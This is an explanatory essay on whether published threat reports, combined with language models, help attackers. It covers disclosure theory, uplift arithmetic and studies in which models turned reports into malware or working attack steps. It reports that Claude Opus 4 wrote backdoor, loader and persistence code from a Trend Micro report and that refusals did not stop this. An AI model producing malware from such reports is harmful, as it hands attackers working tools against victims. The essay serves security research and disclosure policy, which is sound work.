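# Public Threat Reports as Material for Attackers Who Use AI

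## What is in a threat report, and why might AI change who can use it?

A threat report is a published account of an attack, an attacker's methods or a piece of malware (malicious software), written to help others defend themselves. Security companies publish many of these reports, often as blog posts, and government agencies, software makers and independent researchers publish others. The reports are useful because an attacker who broke into one company may well try much the same thing on another. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes the aim as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

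Attackers can read threat reports too. Authors have long accepted that risk, partly because few readers had the skill to turn a description of an attack into a working one. Language models can now write code from prose descriptions, so an old report may be more useful to a criminal today than when it first appeared.

### Who publishes what, and for whom

Threat reports belong to a wider family of defensive publications, which differ in content and readership.

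| Publication | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | How a malicious program works: its parts, how it stays on a machine, how it contacts its operators | Makers of security products, people who write detection rules |
| Incident report | One break-in from start to finish | Staff who watch networks and respond to attacks |
| Vulnerability advisory | A flaw in a product, the versions it affects, what to do | System administrators |
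| Patch note | What a software update changes | Administrators and developers deciding when to update |
| AI company misuse report | How people tried to use a company's models for crime or espionage, and what the company did | Other AI companies, security researchers, officials |
| Biosecurity assessment | How far a technique, a paper or an AI model could help someone cause biological harm | Health and security officials, funders, journal editors |

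The DFIR Report, a website that publishes incident write-ups, shows how detailed such an account can be. In August 2021 it published a walk-through of a single intrusion that began with an Excel file and ended with ransomware across the victim's whole network. Ransomware is malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. A patch note may be only a line or two long, and its author may not think of it as a warning, but it can still show where the flaw was. Biosecurity authors worry more openly about their own readers, and use the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

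### From "this happened" to working code

The least detailed information a report can contain is a basic statement of an event, such as that a certain group has been attacking hospitals since March. That is enough for a hospital's managers to decide that the threat concerns them and to move staff or money, but it gives their technicians nothing to search for.

TTPs, short for tactics, techniques and procedures, describe how an attacker behaves. Johnson and colleagues describe a tactic as a high-level account of that behaviour, a technique as a more detailed one, and a procedure as more detailed still. For APT33, an apparently state-sponsored group that has mostly gone after targets in the United States and Saudi Arabia, the tactic might be getting into a network, the technique sending deceptive emails to a few chosen people, and the procedure attaching documents that imitate real publications.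 Defenders use TTPs to write rules that catch the behaviour whichever files or servers the attacker uses. They also use them for adversary emulation, in which a team replays a known attacker's behaviour in a test network to see whether it triggers alarms.

Indicators of compromise are concrete traces of an attack, such as the fingerprint (or "hash") of a malicious file, a server address or the subject line of an email. Defenders can load them into a firewall to block traffic, or search old logs for them to find out whether somebody got in months ago. The lists can be short, and even a small firm with little or no security staff can use one. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) reports that British officials and industry partners gave defenders nine file hashes and email subject lines, five internet addresses and seven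 domain names for the group APT33. In November 2021, American, British and Australian agencies published an advisory that described the group's methods at length and added eleven more indicators.

Paine and colleagues arrange all this in a "Pyramid of Pain", ordered by how hard each item is for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom, because the slightest change to a file gives it a new hash. Above them are internet addresses, domain names, traces of activity on machines and networks, and the attacker's tools. TTPs are at the top, because changing them can mean planning a new kind of attack. They are also the hardest to work out. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open community for sharing threat data, held about 5.5 million hashes of one common type, some 27,000 malware families and only 631 groups, each defined as a distinct combination of TTPs.

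A list of hashes is little help to an attacker who wants to copy malware, because nobody can rebuild a program from its hash. A careful account of procedures is much more helpful. Procedures are also the layer of the pyramid that stays useful to defenders longest, so an author cannot simply cut the dangerous parts of a report and keep the useful ones.

The last layer is the proof of concept, which is code that shows a vulnerability can be exploited. An administrator can run it to check whether a system is exposed or a fix has worked, but it also leaves an attacker with less work to do than any other layer.

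### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system should not allow. It is called a zero-day while no fix is available, and an n-day once a fix or a description is public. An n-day stays dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. Zero-days cost money, while anyone can read about an n-day for free. *Lessons from the Conti Leaks* (BushidoToken, 2022) reproduces a chat from June 2021 in which a member of the Conti ransomware group passes on an offer of a Windows zero-day for "60k".

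Most of that reading starts from a CVE entry, the flaw's record in a shared public catalogue. According to MITRE, the American non-profit behind the catalogue, a record carries an identifier, a description and references to other material. The identifier lets organisations be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE-2020-5135, for example, refers to a critical memory error in SonicWall's remote-access equipment. An entry by itself does more to identify a flaw than to explain how to exploit it.

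Security researchers have long disagreed about how much to publish about a vulnerability, and when. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, by CERT/CC, which calls itself the world's oldest coordinator of software vulnerabilities, describes the positions. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including proof of concept, with little or no warning to the maker. Under limited disclosure, the finder withholds the code or other technical details to slow attackers down while the maker prepares a fix and users install it. Under coordinated disclosure, which CERT/CC prefers, the finder tells the maker privately, and the two agree on a date and publish together, usually without the full detail. If they cannot agree, the finder may still publish everything.

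The agreed silence in between is called an embargo. It protects users only as long as attackers have not found the flaw themselves, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists evidence of attacks during an embargo among the things that can go wrong. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* suggests that it may be prudent to withhold a report for much longer, until few vulnerable systems remain, if exploitation could endanger lives and there is no sign that attackers know about the flaw.

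### Attackers were already reading

Criminals took an interest in what defenders write even without language models. The best evidence is the leaked internal chats of Conti, a criminal group that took at least $180 million in 2021, according to an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis cited in Krebs on Security (2022). Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022, and two days later someone, apparently a Ukrainian researcher, began posting the chats. *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic study of Conti's business, puts the leak at more than 168,000 messages. The main logs run from June 2020 to February 2022, with gaps, according to KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022).

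Haas, in *Phishing Takeaways from the Conti Ransomware Leaks*, quotes a starter guide that tells Conti recruits to study public sources on the group's activities, because "you will know the part of the tricks that have already been uncovered". The guide also warns that the other side may plant disinformation. In April 2021, Haas's employer, the email security firm Cofense, described a campaign that lured victims into phoning a call centre, and another researcher put a recording of such a call on YouTube. A Conti member showed his boss the publicity and said it would not affect the work much. He seems to have been right, since the group used the same trick to deliver its ransomware later that year.

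Members also read about other attackers. BushidoToken shows one member mentioning reports on Turla, an espionage group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB.

This shows that attackers read threat reports, but it is weaker evidence that they built things from what they read. Where the chats show Conti copying a rival, it started from the rival's software. According to KELA's translation, Conti's boss, who went by "Stern", asked a manager in July 2020 to find samples of two competing ransomware programs and have a coder develop a new one from them. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) describes a team of reverse engineers, who take finished programs apart to learn how they work. Conti is also just one large group, and nobody has comparable records for the others.

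The chats show more clearly what stood between a public description and a usable tool. Trellix's *Conti Leaks* recounts that in February 2021 Stern asked all his contacts who could work out the vulnerability in SonicWall and make a working scanner for it, a program to find exposed machines. A member replied with the number, CVE-2020-5135, to check that he had the right one. SonicWall had fixed the flaw around the previous November, so anyone could look up the information, but Stern lacked someone who could use it. In April the group was looking into buying SonicWall equipment, and in June another member reported that he had "figured out the SonicWall". Trellix found little more on the matter, so it isn't clear that the scanner ever worked.

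Such people were expensive and hard to find. KELA reports that in July 2021 Conti employed more than 100 people and budgeted $164,800 for that month's salaries. Check Point Research found that Conti's recruiters complained about large numbers of irrelevant candidates.

### What the worry is, and three ways to get it wrong

The worry is that AI will ease this bottleneck. To use a threat report, an attacker has to understand it, notice what it leaves out, fill the gaps, write the code, and test and repair it. That used to take one or more skilled people. A language model can do part of the work, so people who could not have used the report before now can, and people who already could can use it faster. Robert McArdle, a research director at the security company Trend Micro, says in ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* that a novice can get to "reasonably okay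 malware" and a skilled attacker can get up to speed faster on something more advanced. Biology has a similar gap between reading a paper and making an experiment work, although part of the skill there is manual.

In guidance published in 2016, Johnson and colleagues warned that sharing too much threat information could expose a defender's own capabilities and prompt attackers to change their behaviour. Their list of the difficulties of sharing does not include the risk that a reader could build an attack from its description.

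People who discuss the newer fear often treat three separate questions as one: whether a model can turn a report into a working attack, whether it needs the report's detail to do so, and whether real attackers use models this way. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the other two.

The difference between capability and detail is easiest to see with a little arithmetic. Researchers use the word uplift for the increase in what someone can do with a given aid, compared with what they could do without it. Here there are two aids, the model and the report. Write S for the share of attempts that succeed. Then:

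- uplift from the model = S(model and report) − S(report alone)
- uplift from the report = S(model and report) − S(model alone)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed 5% of the time with the report alone, 40% with the model alone and 45% with both. The model adds 40 percentage points to what the report achieves alone, while the report adds only 5 to what the model achieves alone. An experimenter who ran only the combined test would see 45% and might well blame the report. Redaction, which means leaving out, blurring or restricting the risky details, could remove at most those 5 points. With other numbers, it could remove nearly all of the attackers' success. The result also depends heavily on what "model alone" means, since a model with the CVE number and a web search already has outside information to work with.

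Neither formula covers what attackers actually do, and this is where imprecise claims mislead most. ITPro reported in its headline that hackers are already using AI on threat reports. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* (Flores, Huq and colleagues), the research behind that headline, describes a test that Trend Micro staff ran on one of the company's own publications. McArdle did tell ITPro that criminals write malware with AI help and discuss it on their forums, but they can do that without a threat report.

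Evidence of what attackers do in practice has to come from other sources, such as leaked chats, captured malware and AI companies' records of their users. Even there, imitation may be hard to recognise. Flores and colleagues point out that it makes it harder for analysts who rely only on TTPs and indicators to work out who was behind an attack. An attacker who has followed a report closely may look to them like the group it describes.

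## When does publishing an attack's details help defenders more than attackers?

Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. Armies take the opposite view, that "loose lips sink ships". In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, published a model of when each slogan is right.

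*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of Swire's article, describes two effects of a disclosure. Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Either effect can be small or large, which makes four cases.

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
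|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: depends which effect is larger |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: makes little difference | Military: keep it secret |

A detailed threat report usually belongs in the top right-hand box, where neither slogan settles the matter.

### When secrecy works

An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses a pit covered in leaves to explain how armies and programmers differ. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he survives or a friend sees him fall, the next one walks around it. So the value of hiding something depends on how many attempts attackers get, how much they learn from each one, and whether they tell each other. Soldiers die storming a walled city, and an army may get only one try. A hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times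 and lose almost nothing. The US military was then reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Secrecy works better the more each attack resembles a first attack, and the 2004 article calls this deciding quality "uniqueness".

The answer also depends on how defenders adapt. If they keep changing their hidden defenses, attackers can't rely on what they learned from earlier attacks, which is why people change their passwords. Defenders can also use what they learn from a disclosure to become safer over time. Swire expected this to matter most in software, which is full of bugs that outsiders may be better placed to find. If defenders have already fixed everything they can, publishing a remaining flaw only helps attackers.

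Publicity sometimes makes defenders act. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied when governments should release information that terrorists could use. They cite official reports on weak defences at American commercial nuclear plants. These reports would have interested an attacker, but they also played a key part in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

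Swire makes an exception for surveillance. Attackers can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is, so its location can stay secret through repeated attacks. Threat reports reveal similar information when they explain how a company noticed an intruder. The intruder already knows the rest of what the report describes, because he did it, but he doesn't know which step gave him away.

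The remaining details are new to other attackers, and the 2001 draft relied on a protection against them that language models may weaken. Swire's interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed instructions without understanding them and were stuck if a step failed. Richard Smith, a privacy and security expert, took advantage of this by describing flaws in terms general enough that professionals understood the problem but most hackers could not reproduce the attack. This works only if less skilled readers cannot get help with the steps they don't understand.

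Some security specialists disliked the model. In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) called it "academic fluff" and rejected the comparison with physical defences. He also objected that a hacker can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire answered that the number of attempts was exactly his point. Aitel replied that they meant different things by "attack". He meant studying a program for flaws, generally on a machine he controlled, not breaking into someone else's networked computer. Secrecy does little to protect mass-market software from either kind of attack, because anyone can get a copy to study.

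Shostack raised a better objection in *Swire on Disclosure*. The 2004 model has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, but L can only be "high" or "low". Shostack thought L was harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and warned that defenders who underestimate it will assume they have weeks when they don't. L is even harder to estimate now because it depends on which AI model the attacker is using.

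*Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argued that he had slightly missed the point of the programmers' slogan. Cryptographers do keep secrets, but they prefer to rely on numeric keys, because they can replace a leaked key and calculate how hard a key is to guess. By that standard, a detail left out of a threat report is a poor secret, because nobody can change it once it is out or calculate how long a reader with a good AI model will take to work it out.

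Park and Park's *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) supports the slogan with a mathematical model. In the model, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws, and closed systems cost more to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers are more willing to bear that cost because they generally expect larger rewards. With enough hackers, a malicious one is therefore more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free. It also concerns who finds an unknown flaw first. By the time somebody writes a threat report, an attacker has often already found the flaw, and the writer has to decide how much to tell other attackers.

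### Why software may be a special case

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against applying the programmers' view to other fields. They were writing after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose largest versions OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and critics who wanted a full release took their arguments from the same field.

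On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask about "counterfactual possession", or whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other. They then ask about "absorption and application capacity", or whether attackers will read the publication, understand it and supply whatever else they need to act on it. A publication that contains everything attackers need is far more dangerous than one that also requires money and years of practice.

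The same two tests apply to defenders. How much publication helps them also depends on how many more people will look for a solution because of it, whether an effective solution exists, and whether that solution can reach everybody who needs it.

Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Biologists are more cautious about publishing, partly because some viruses have no vaccine. Nuclear engineering does worst on these tests, because a centrifuge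 blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. When they wrote, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. That trick works because people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can change. Some threat reports raise the same problem. A vendor can respond to a report of a flaw in remote-access equipment with a software update, but if the report describes a fake call centre, like the one Conti used, defenders can only advise people to be careful.

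Even in software, coordinated disclosure protects people only if the timing is right. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list three conditions: attackers don't yet know the flaw, the maker can patch it before somebody else finds it, and turning the patch into an attack takes longer than installing it. They argue that AI is making all three harder to meet, and that reverse-engineering a patch now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

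The field data so far count against the idea that the old disclosure timetable has already collapsed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives makers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The survey also found no noticeable shortening of the time from disclosure to attack. These figures are still compatible with Landolt and colleagues' account, because an attack can become much easier to build before many people try to build it.

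It is also unclear whether AI is improving repair faster than attack. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models on flaws in five software environments that were not public. The models scored better at repair than at attack in two environments and worse in three. Repairs could also be incomplete. In 92 of 524 test intervals, a different exploit succeeded after the original one had stopped working.

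### An idea and its details

Authors who redact a report usually remove the specifics and keep the general idea. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls the risk from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, a data hazard, and the risk from a general idea, even without detailed data, an idea hazard. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance needed by "a suitably prepared developer", who can work out the details.

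Redaction deals with data hazards but does little about idea hazards, and the line between the two depends on the reader. In 2015, a novice could do nothing practical with the idea that "there is a memory error in how this product handles long requests." A reader whose AI model can find the error and write code to exploit it has less need of the data, so that one-sentence summary alone may be a hazard.

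Bostrom also describes an attention hazard. Attackers have countless options, and drawing attention to an especially good one saves them a search even if everything about it is already public. Clumsy secrecy, such as leaving one conspicuous gap in a report, can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

### Putting a price on one detail

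These theories can be reduced to a short expression for a single detail, such as a paragraph explaining how a piece of malware avoids detection:

extra harm = N × (P with the detail − P without it) × H

Publishing a detail of an attack is worthwhile if B, the loss that defenders avoid by having it, is larger than the extra harm from attackers. That extra harm is the increase in N × P × H, where N is the number of attackers who try, P is each attacker's chance of success, and H is the harm from one success.

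Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use much the same factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. But they compare attackers with and without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) likewise defines harmful uplift as what a model adds to documents, search engines and software that are already available. Both therefore measure uplift from the model, but the harm from publishing a detail depends on how much the report itself helps attackers.

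Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 attackers each try once, each successful attack does $100,000 of harm, and publishing the detail saves defenders $10 million.

| Attackers' help | Succeed without the detail | Succeed with it | Extra successes | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 3% | 20 | $2 million |
| Middling model | 10% | 35% | 250 | $25 million |
| Very strong model | 80% | 85% | 50 | $5 million |

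The break-even point is 10 percentage points, since 1,000 × 10% × $100,000 is $10 million. Attackers with no model mostly can't use the detail, so the author should publish it. Attackers with a middling model can use it but could seldom have worked it out without the report, so the author should withhold it. Attackers with a very strong model mostly don't need it, so the author should publish it.

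Better models thus first raise the value of a published detail to an attacker and may later lower it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same pattern for human skill. The people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A model adds to its user's abilities, which can move them into the zone and perhaps past it, where they could discover the knowledge without the publication. The zone also differs between parts of a publication. Finished exploit code is most useful to people with little skill, while a scientific insight is most useful to experts who could almost have reached it themselves.

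When the detail is withheld, attackers in the example succeed 10 times with no model, 100 times with a middling one and 800 times with a very strong one. Redaction matters less with the very strong model because so many attacks succeed anyway, not because victims are safer.

Real attackers won't all have the same model, and Shevlane and Dafoe insist on counting all of them, not just the most capable. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 have no model, 250 have a middling one and 50 have a very strong one. Publishing the detail then adds 79 successes, or $7.9 million of harm, and the author should publish, though only by a narrow margin. If 150 of the unaided attackers get a middling model, the harm rises to about $11.4 million and the author should not publish, so the decision depends almost entirely on how many attackers have a middling model.

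### What the result depends on

The later fall happens only if a model can work out the detail itself, which is plausible for code that exploits a known flaw. No model can deduce a strong random password or a private encryption key, so those details will stay valuable to attackers however good models get. Swire takes the case for openness seriously in a 2004 article but still warns against publishing them. For other details, only tests with and without the description can show which row of the table resembles today's models.

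The example also keeps N fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the harm that AI adds to cybercrime, assumes instead that AI draws in new, less skilled attackers, most of whom fail against the hardest targets. A widely read report could attract some of them, which is Bostrom's attention hazard again. Suppose it attracts 500 more people with very strong models, and only 20% of them succeed. Their 100 successes, added to the 50 in the table's last row, raise the extra harm to $15 million, so the author should withhold the details after all.

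B may also change, because defenders can use a very strong model to reconstruct the missing paragraph too, which makes the published detail worth less to them. If B dropped from $10 million to $4 million, even the $5 million in the last row would exceed it. In Landolt and colleagues' game-theoretic model, defenders' welfare depends on how far their AI is ahead of the attackers', and giving both sides the same better model does not help defenders and can leave them worse off. The capability figures behind that result come from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers.

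Human experts also have trouble estimating such figures. Murray and colleagues asked nine experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of attack, and the answers varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities of success. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the study's exact numbers. An author estimating N and H for one paragraph of a report will have even less information.

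A detail about a software flaw also becomes less useful to attackers as people install the fix. If 5% of the initially vulnerable machines get the update each day, half are safe after ten days and all are safe after twenty. The values of H and P in the expression therefore apply only to a particular date.

Finally, the expression applies to one detail at a time, which can mislead when details substitute for each other. If two reports each contain a different paragraph that is enough to complete the same attack, each author can correctly say that removing their own paragraph would change nothing while the other is still public. If both reason this way, both paragraphs stay public and attackers can complete the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tell researchers to disregard the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

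## Can a language model turn a threat report into working malware?

In 2025, Robert McArdle and his colleagues at Trend Micro tested whether a language model could turn a threat report into working malware. McArdle told Williams (2025), in *How ‘Vibe-Coded’ Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters*, that the idea came from using AI to write quick prototypes. His team found that more detailed specifications produced better programs, then realised that many of the papers they and other companies publish are "effectively a specification for what the malware does".

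### The Earth Alux experiment

The researchers picked a report by their own company, Trend Micro, called *The Espionage Toolkit of Earth Alux*. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, dates the report to 31 March 2025. Earth Alux is a China-linked group that spies on governments and companies in the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. Its main tool is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting remote control of a machine.

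The report is very detailed. It lists what the backdoor can do, shows the layout of its configuration and messages in tables, gives examples of command lines that defenders might find in their logs, and links to a separate list of indicators of compromise. But the analysts marked several fields in the tables as unknown, and they could describe some of the group's other tools only by what those tools appeared to do.

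Flores and colleagues gave this report to Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and published the results that September. The model wrote several parts of the toolkit: a first-stage backdoor, code for communicating with its operators, code for staying on an infected machine, and a loader, which starts other malicious code. The first version was in Python, and the researchers then had the model rewrite it in C. Refusals by AI models did not prevent the experiment.

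The code resembled the original malware only where the report had described it. When a report leaves out details, a model has to invent code that does the same job. That may be good enough for an attacker who just wants a working backdoor, but it is a bigger problem for one who wants to pass as Earth Alux.

The code also needed more work. McArdle told ITPro that it took "a little bit of tweaking" and that the model had saved a lot of effort. The published write-up, however, calls technical expertise "essential" for turning the model's draft into functional malware. Both descriptions can be true, because the people tweaking the code were professional malware researchers, and a repair that was small for them could stop a beginner completely.

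The experiment is weak evidence. Flores and colleagues used a single report, and they don't say how many attempts they made, how long the repairs took or what share of the code worked. They describe no control condition, such as asking the same model for a similar spying tool without showing it the report. Their claim that more detailed reports lead to more accurate code is therefore an informed impression, not a measurement. The model they used is also out of date, and newer ones write much better code.

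Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, give a rough idea of what a control condition might have shown. They gave eight small open models 120 general descriptions of malicious behaviour, with no threat report, and asked for a Windows and a Linux program for each. In 977 of the 1,920 cases, the system produced a program that could run. This shows that even weak models can produce some kind of malware without a report to copy, but it isn't a true comparison, because the models differed and nobody was trying to match a particular group's toolkit.

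### How the press told it

Some of the coverage reported a laboratory test as news about criminals. ITPro does this in its headline and opening paragraphs, though McArdle describes the test correctly further down. Williams writes that criminals can generate convincing imitations "in minutes", although the researchers published no timings.

heise online's *Vibe malware* is more accurate. It describes the work as the researchers' own test and mentions that the code still needed reworking. Flores and colleagues do say that attackers read security blogs and that some state-backed groups have taken up AI early. They don't report catching anyone doing the two things together. Nor did they conclude that companies should stop publishing, though McArdle suggested leaving out some of the low-level code.

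### Defenders automate the same step

Better measurements come from researchers who build such systems for defenders. In adversary emulation, a security team runs a scenario, a sequence of commands that imitates a known attacker. Writing one by hand takes a long time. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ATT&CK Evaluations, a well-known public library, released only 14 scenarios between 2019 and 2025. ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use.

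*From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes AURORA, a system used to build attacks from 250 threat reports. AURORA needs a report, a description of the test network and a library of 5,555 ready-made actions from five existing attack tools. A language model identifies the techniques in the report. A planning program then links actions so that earlier steps provide what later ones need, favoring actions that resemble those in the report. The result is a script that carries out a multi-stage attack.

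AURORA imitates the general behaviour described in a report using the tools in its library, but does not rebuild the malware itself. If the report names a program that isn't in the library, AURORA uses a similar one. When Wang and colleagues had only three known steps for Silver Fox, a hacking group active since 2024, AURORA added nine more to make a complete attack. Those nine steps are plausible, but they aren't evidence of what Silver Fox did.

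Unlike Trend Micro, Wang and colleagues also compared attacks planned with and without a report. For each of 50 reports, they had AURORA plan one attack with the report as a guide and another without it. The guided attacks contained an average of 16.98 of the techniques in the report. The unguided ones contained 13.02, about three quarters as many, presumably because many attacks have the same common steps. The comparison measures how closely an attack resembles a report, not whether the report makes the attack more likely to succeed.

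Choi and colleagues' system, published in July 2026, is closer to the Trend Micro experiment because the model writes the commands itself. The researchers gave it a description of the test network and 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency. The reports average 41.5 pages and describe real break-ins down to file paths and commands. The model works out what the attacker was trying to achieve at each stage, then writes commands for the test network. Other software runs the commands, and when one fails, the model receives the error and tries to fix it, up to three times.

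With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of four models overall, the system produced 27.3 steps per report on average. Preparing them took about three minutes and cost 35 cents. The attacks built from all 11 reports succeeded in stealing data, encrypting it or both.

Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX*, started with only the structured data in MITRE's catalogue, which records that an attacker used a technique but leaves out the order of the steps, the settings and the conditions each step needs. They tested model-written procedures for 101 techniques from eight attack campaigns.

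| Input | Source of the commands | Ran at first | Ran after automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entries for eight campaigns (Ferraz and colleagues) | Language model | 37.6% | Not tested |
| Ten shorter reports from AURORA's collection (Choi and colleagues) | Language model | 32.9% | 65.2% |
| The same ten reports, AURORA's own attacks (Choi and colleagues) | Library of existing tools | 60.7% | Not tested |
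| Eleven long Korean reports (Choi and colleagues) | Language model | 69.6% | 84.2% |

Choi and colleagues suggest that the model made more mistakes with AURORA's reports because they gave it fewer details to work from. Those reports average 5,561 words, while the Korean reports they used average 30,840. This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it, because AURORA's reports also described different attacks and came with a different test network. The difference in results might shrink or grow if somebody cut the Korean reports to 5,561 words and tested the attacks on the same machines.

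The table also shows that repair nearly doubled the share of working steps on the shorter reports, putting the model's commands slightly ahead of AURORA's ready-made ones. A missing detail matters less if the model can guess, read the error message and guess again.

### Where the attempts fail

Choi and colleagues counted 476 failed steps with Sonnet 4.5 over five runs of each Korean report, most of them for mundane reasons. The model had written the command incorrectly in 245 of them. Another 117 failed because the attacker lacked permission or something earlier had gone wrong. The rest referred to things that didn't exist on the network, ran out of time or failed in ways the system could not repair. Automatic repair fixed 156 of the 476, about a third.

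Results varied widely between reports. In one, many of the failures came from a single repeated mistake, and repair raised the share of working steps by 34 percentage points. In another, repair raised the share by only 3 points. In a third, the attack depended on one early step, and when it failed, so did every later step that needed it.

Ferraz and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Most of their failures came from small errors in settings, not from misunderstanding the attacker's goal, and many more procedures worked once a person had corrected them. Trend Micro's researchers likewise found that the model completes most of the task and an experienced person finishes it. But Choi and colleagues' repair step already does some of this final work without a person. All four of their models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models probably need less help.

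The attacks also reproduced, on average, only 52% of the techniques in the Korean reports. In one run based on a report about targeted email attacks, the system reproduced 19 techniques and left out 35, although it kept the overall course of the attack. The model had merged some techniques into other steps. For example, it created and started a malicious service in a single command.

Gaps like these matter to a defender who wants to rehearse everything a group does, but a criminal can do without half of the techniques if the rest lead to the data. A model can also get a high success rate by attempting less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of working steps after repair, 88%, but its attacks were only about half as long as Sonnet 4.5's.

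### What the laboratory supplies

All these systems had help that a real attacker would have to find or do without. Choi and colleagues gave the model a document with the addresses of the machines, working account names and passwords, and the location of the files to steal. The attack tools were already on a server. A control program on the first machine ran the commands and sent back the error messages that made repair possible.

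Nobody was defending the network either. The test machines failed checks for the firewall, antivirus software and the latest security updates, and the researchers had turned off Windows Defender on purpose. Choi and colleagues still call the machines adequately secured, because they passed 91% of the checks in a Korean government guide. The researchers measured only whether the commands ran. In a real company, a series of failed commands might well set off an alarm before the third try.

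AURORA also starts with information about the target's operating systems, software, known flaws and network layout. Ferraz and colleagues went further and built the flaws each attack needed into their test machines. They describe their results as a check that the reconstructed procedures are coherent, not a replay of past break-ins.

*AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) measured how much of a test environment comes from public data. The environments for 20 attack campaigns contained 139 elements, such as operating systems, programs and files. MITRE's structured data supplied 24.5% of the elements, human analysts had to invent 59.0%, and the researchers' software filled in the rest from incomplete hints. Almost 98% of the programs and tools in the main part of MITRE's catalogue had no version number, and the version often decides whether an attack works. Full prose reports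 can contain more than the catalogue does, so these figures overstate how much a reader of those reports would lack.

Unlike a laboratory, an attacker doesn't need to invent the network, because the victim has already built it, but does need to find out what is in it. Some of the missing details may not matter. In one test, Barbieri and colleagues replaced the web server with a different product, and the same password-guessing attack ran as before. An attack on a flaw in one version of a program would be much more likely to fail after such a change.

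### Copying a group to mislead investigators

The Trend Micro experiment also raised the problem of attackers imitating one another, which has little to do with beginners. Investigators work out who was behind an attack partly by comparing it with earlier attacks. According to Flores and colleagues, attackers have long tried to exploit this by borrowing another group's tools, using servers that investigators associate with somebody else or planting false clues. North Korean groups, for example, have put Russian-language text in their programs. An imitator can learn from a detailed report which features investigators know about, and can use a model to reproduce many of them quickly.

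heise online sees this as the main attraction of copycat malware. Beginners would still struggle to finish the code, while an established group could finish it easily and might want investigators to blame a rival. This is a reasonable guess about motives, but Flores and colleagues give no example of a group that has used AI and a published report in this way.

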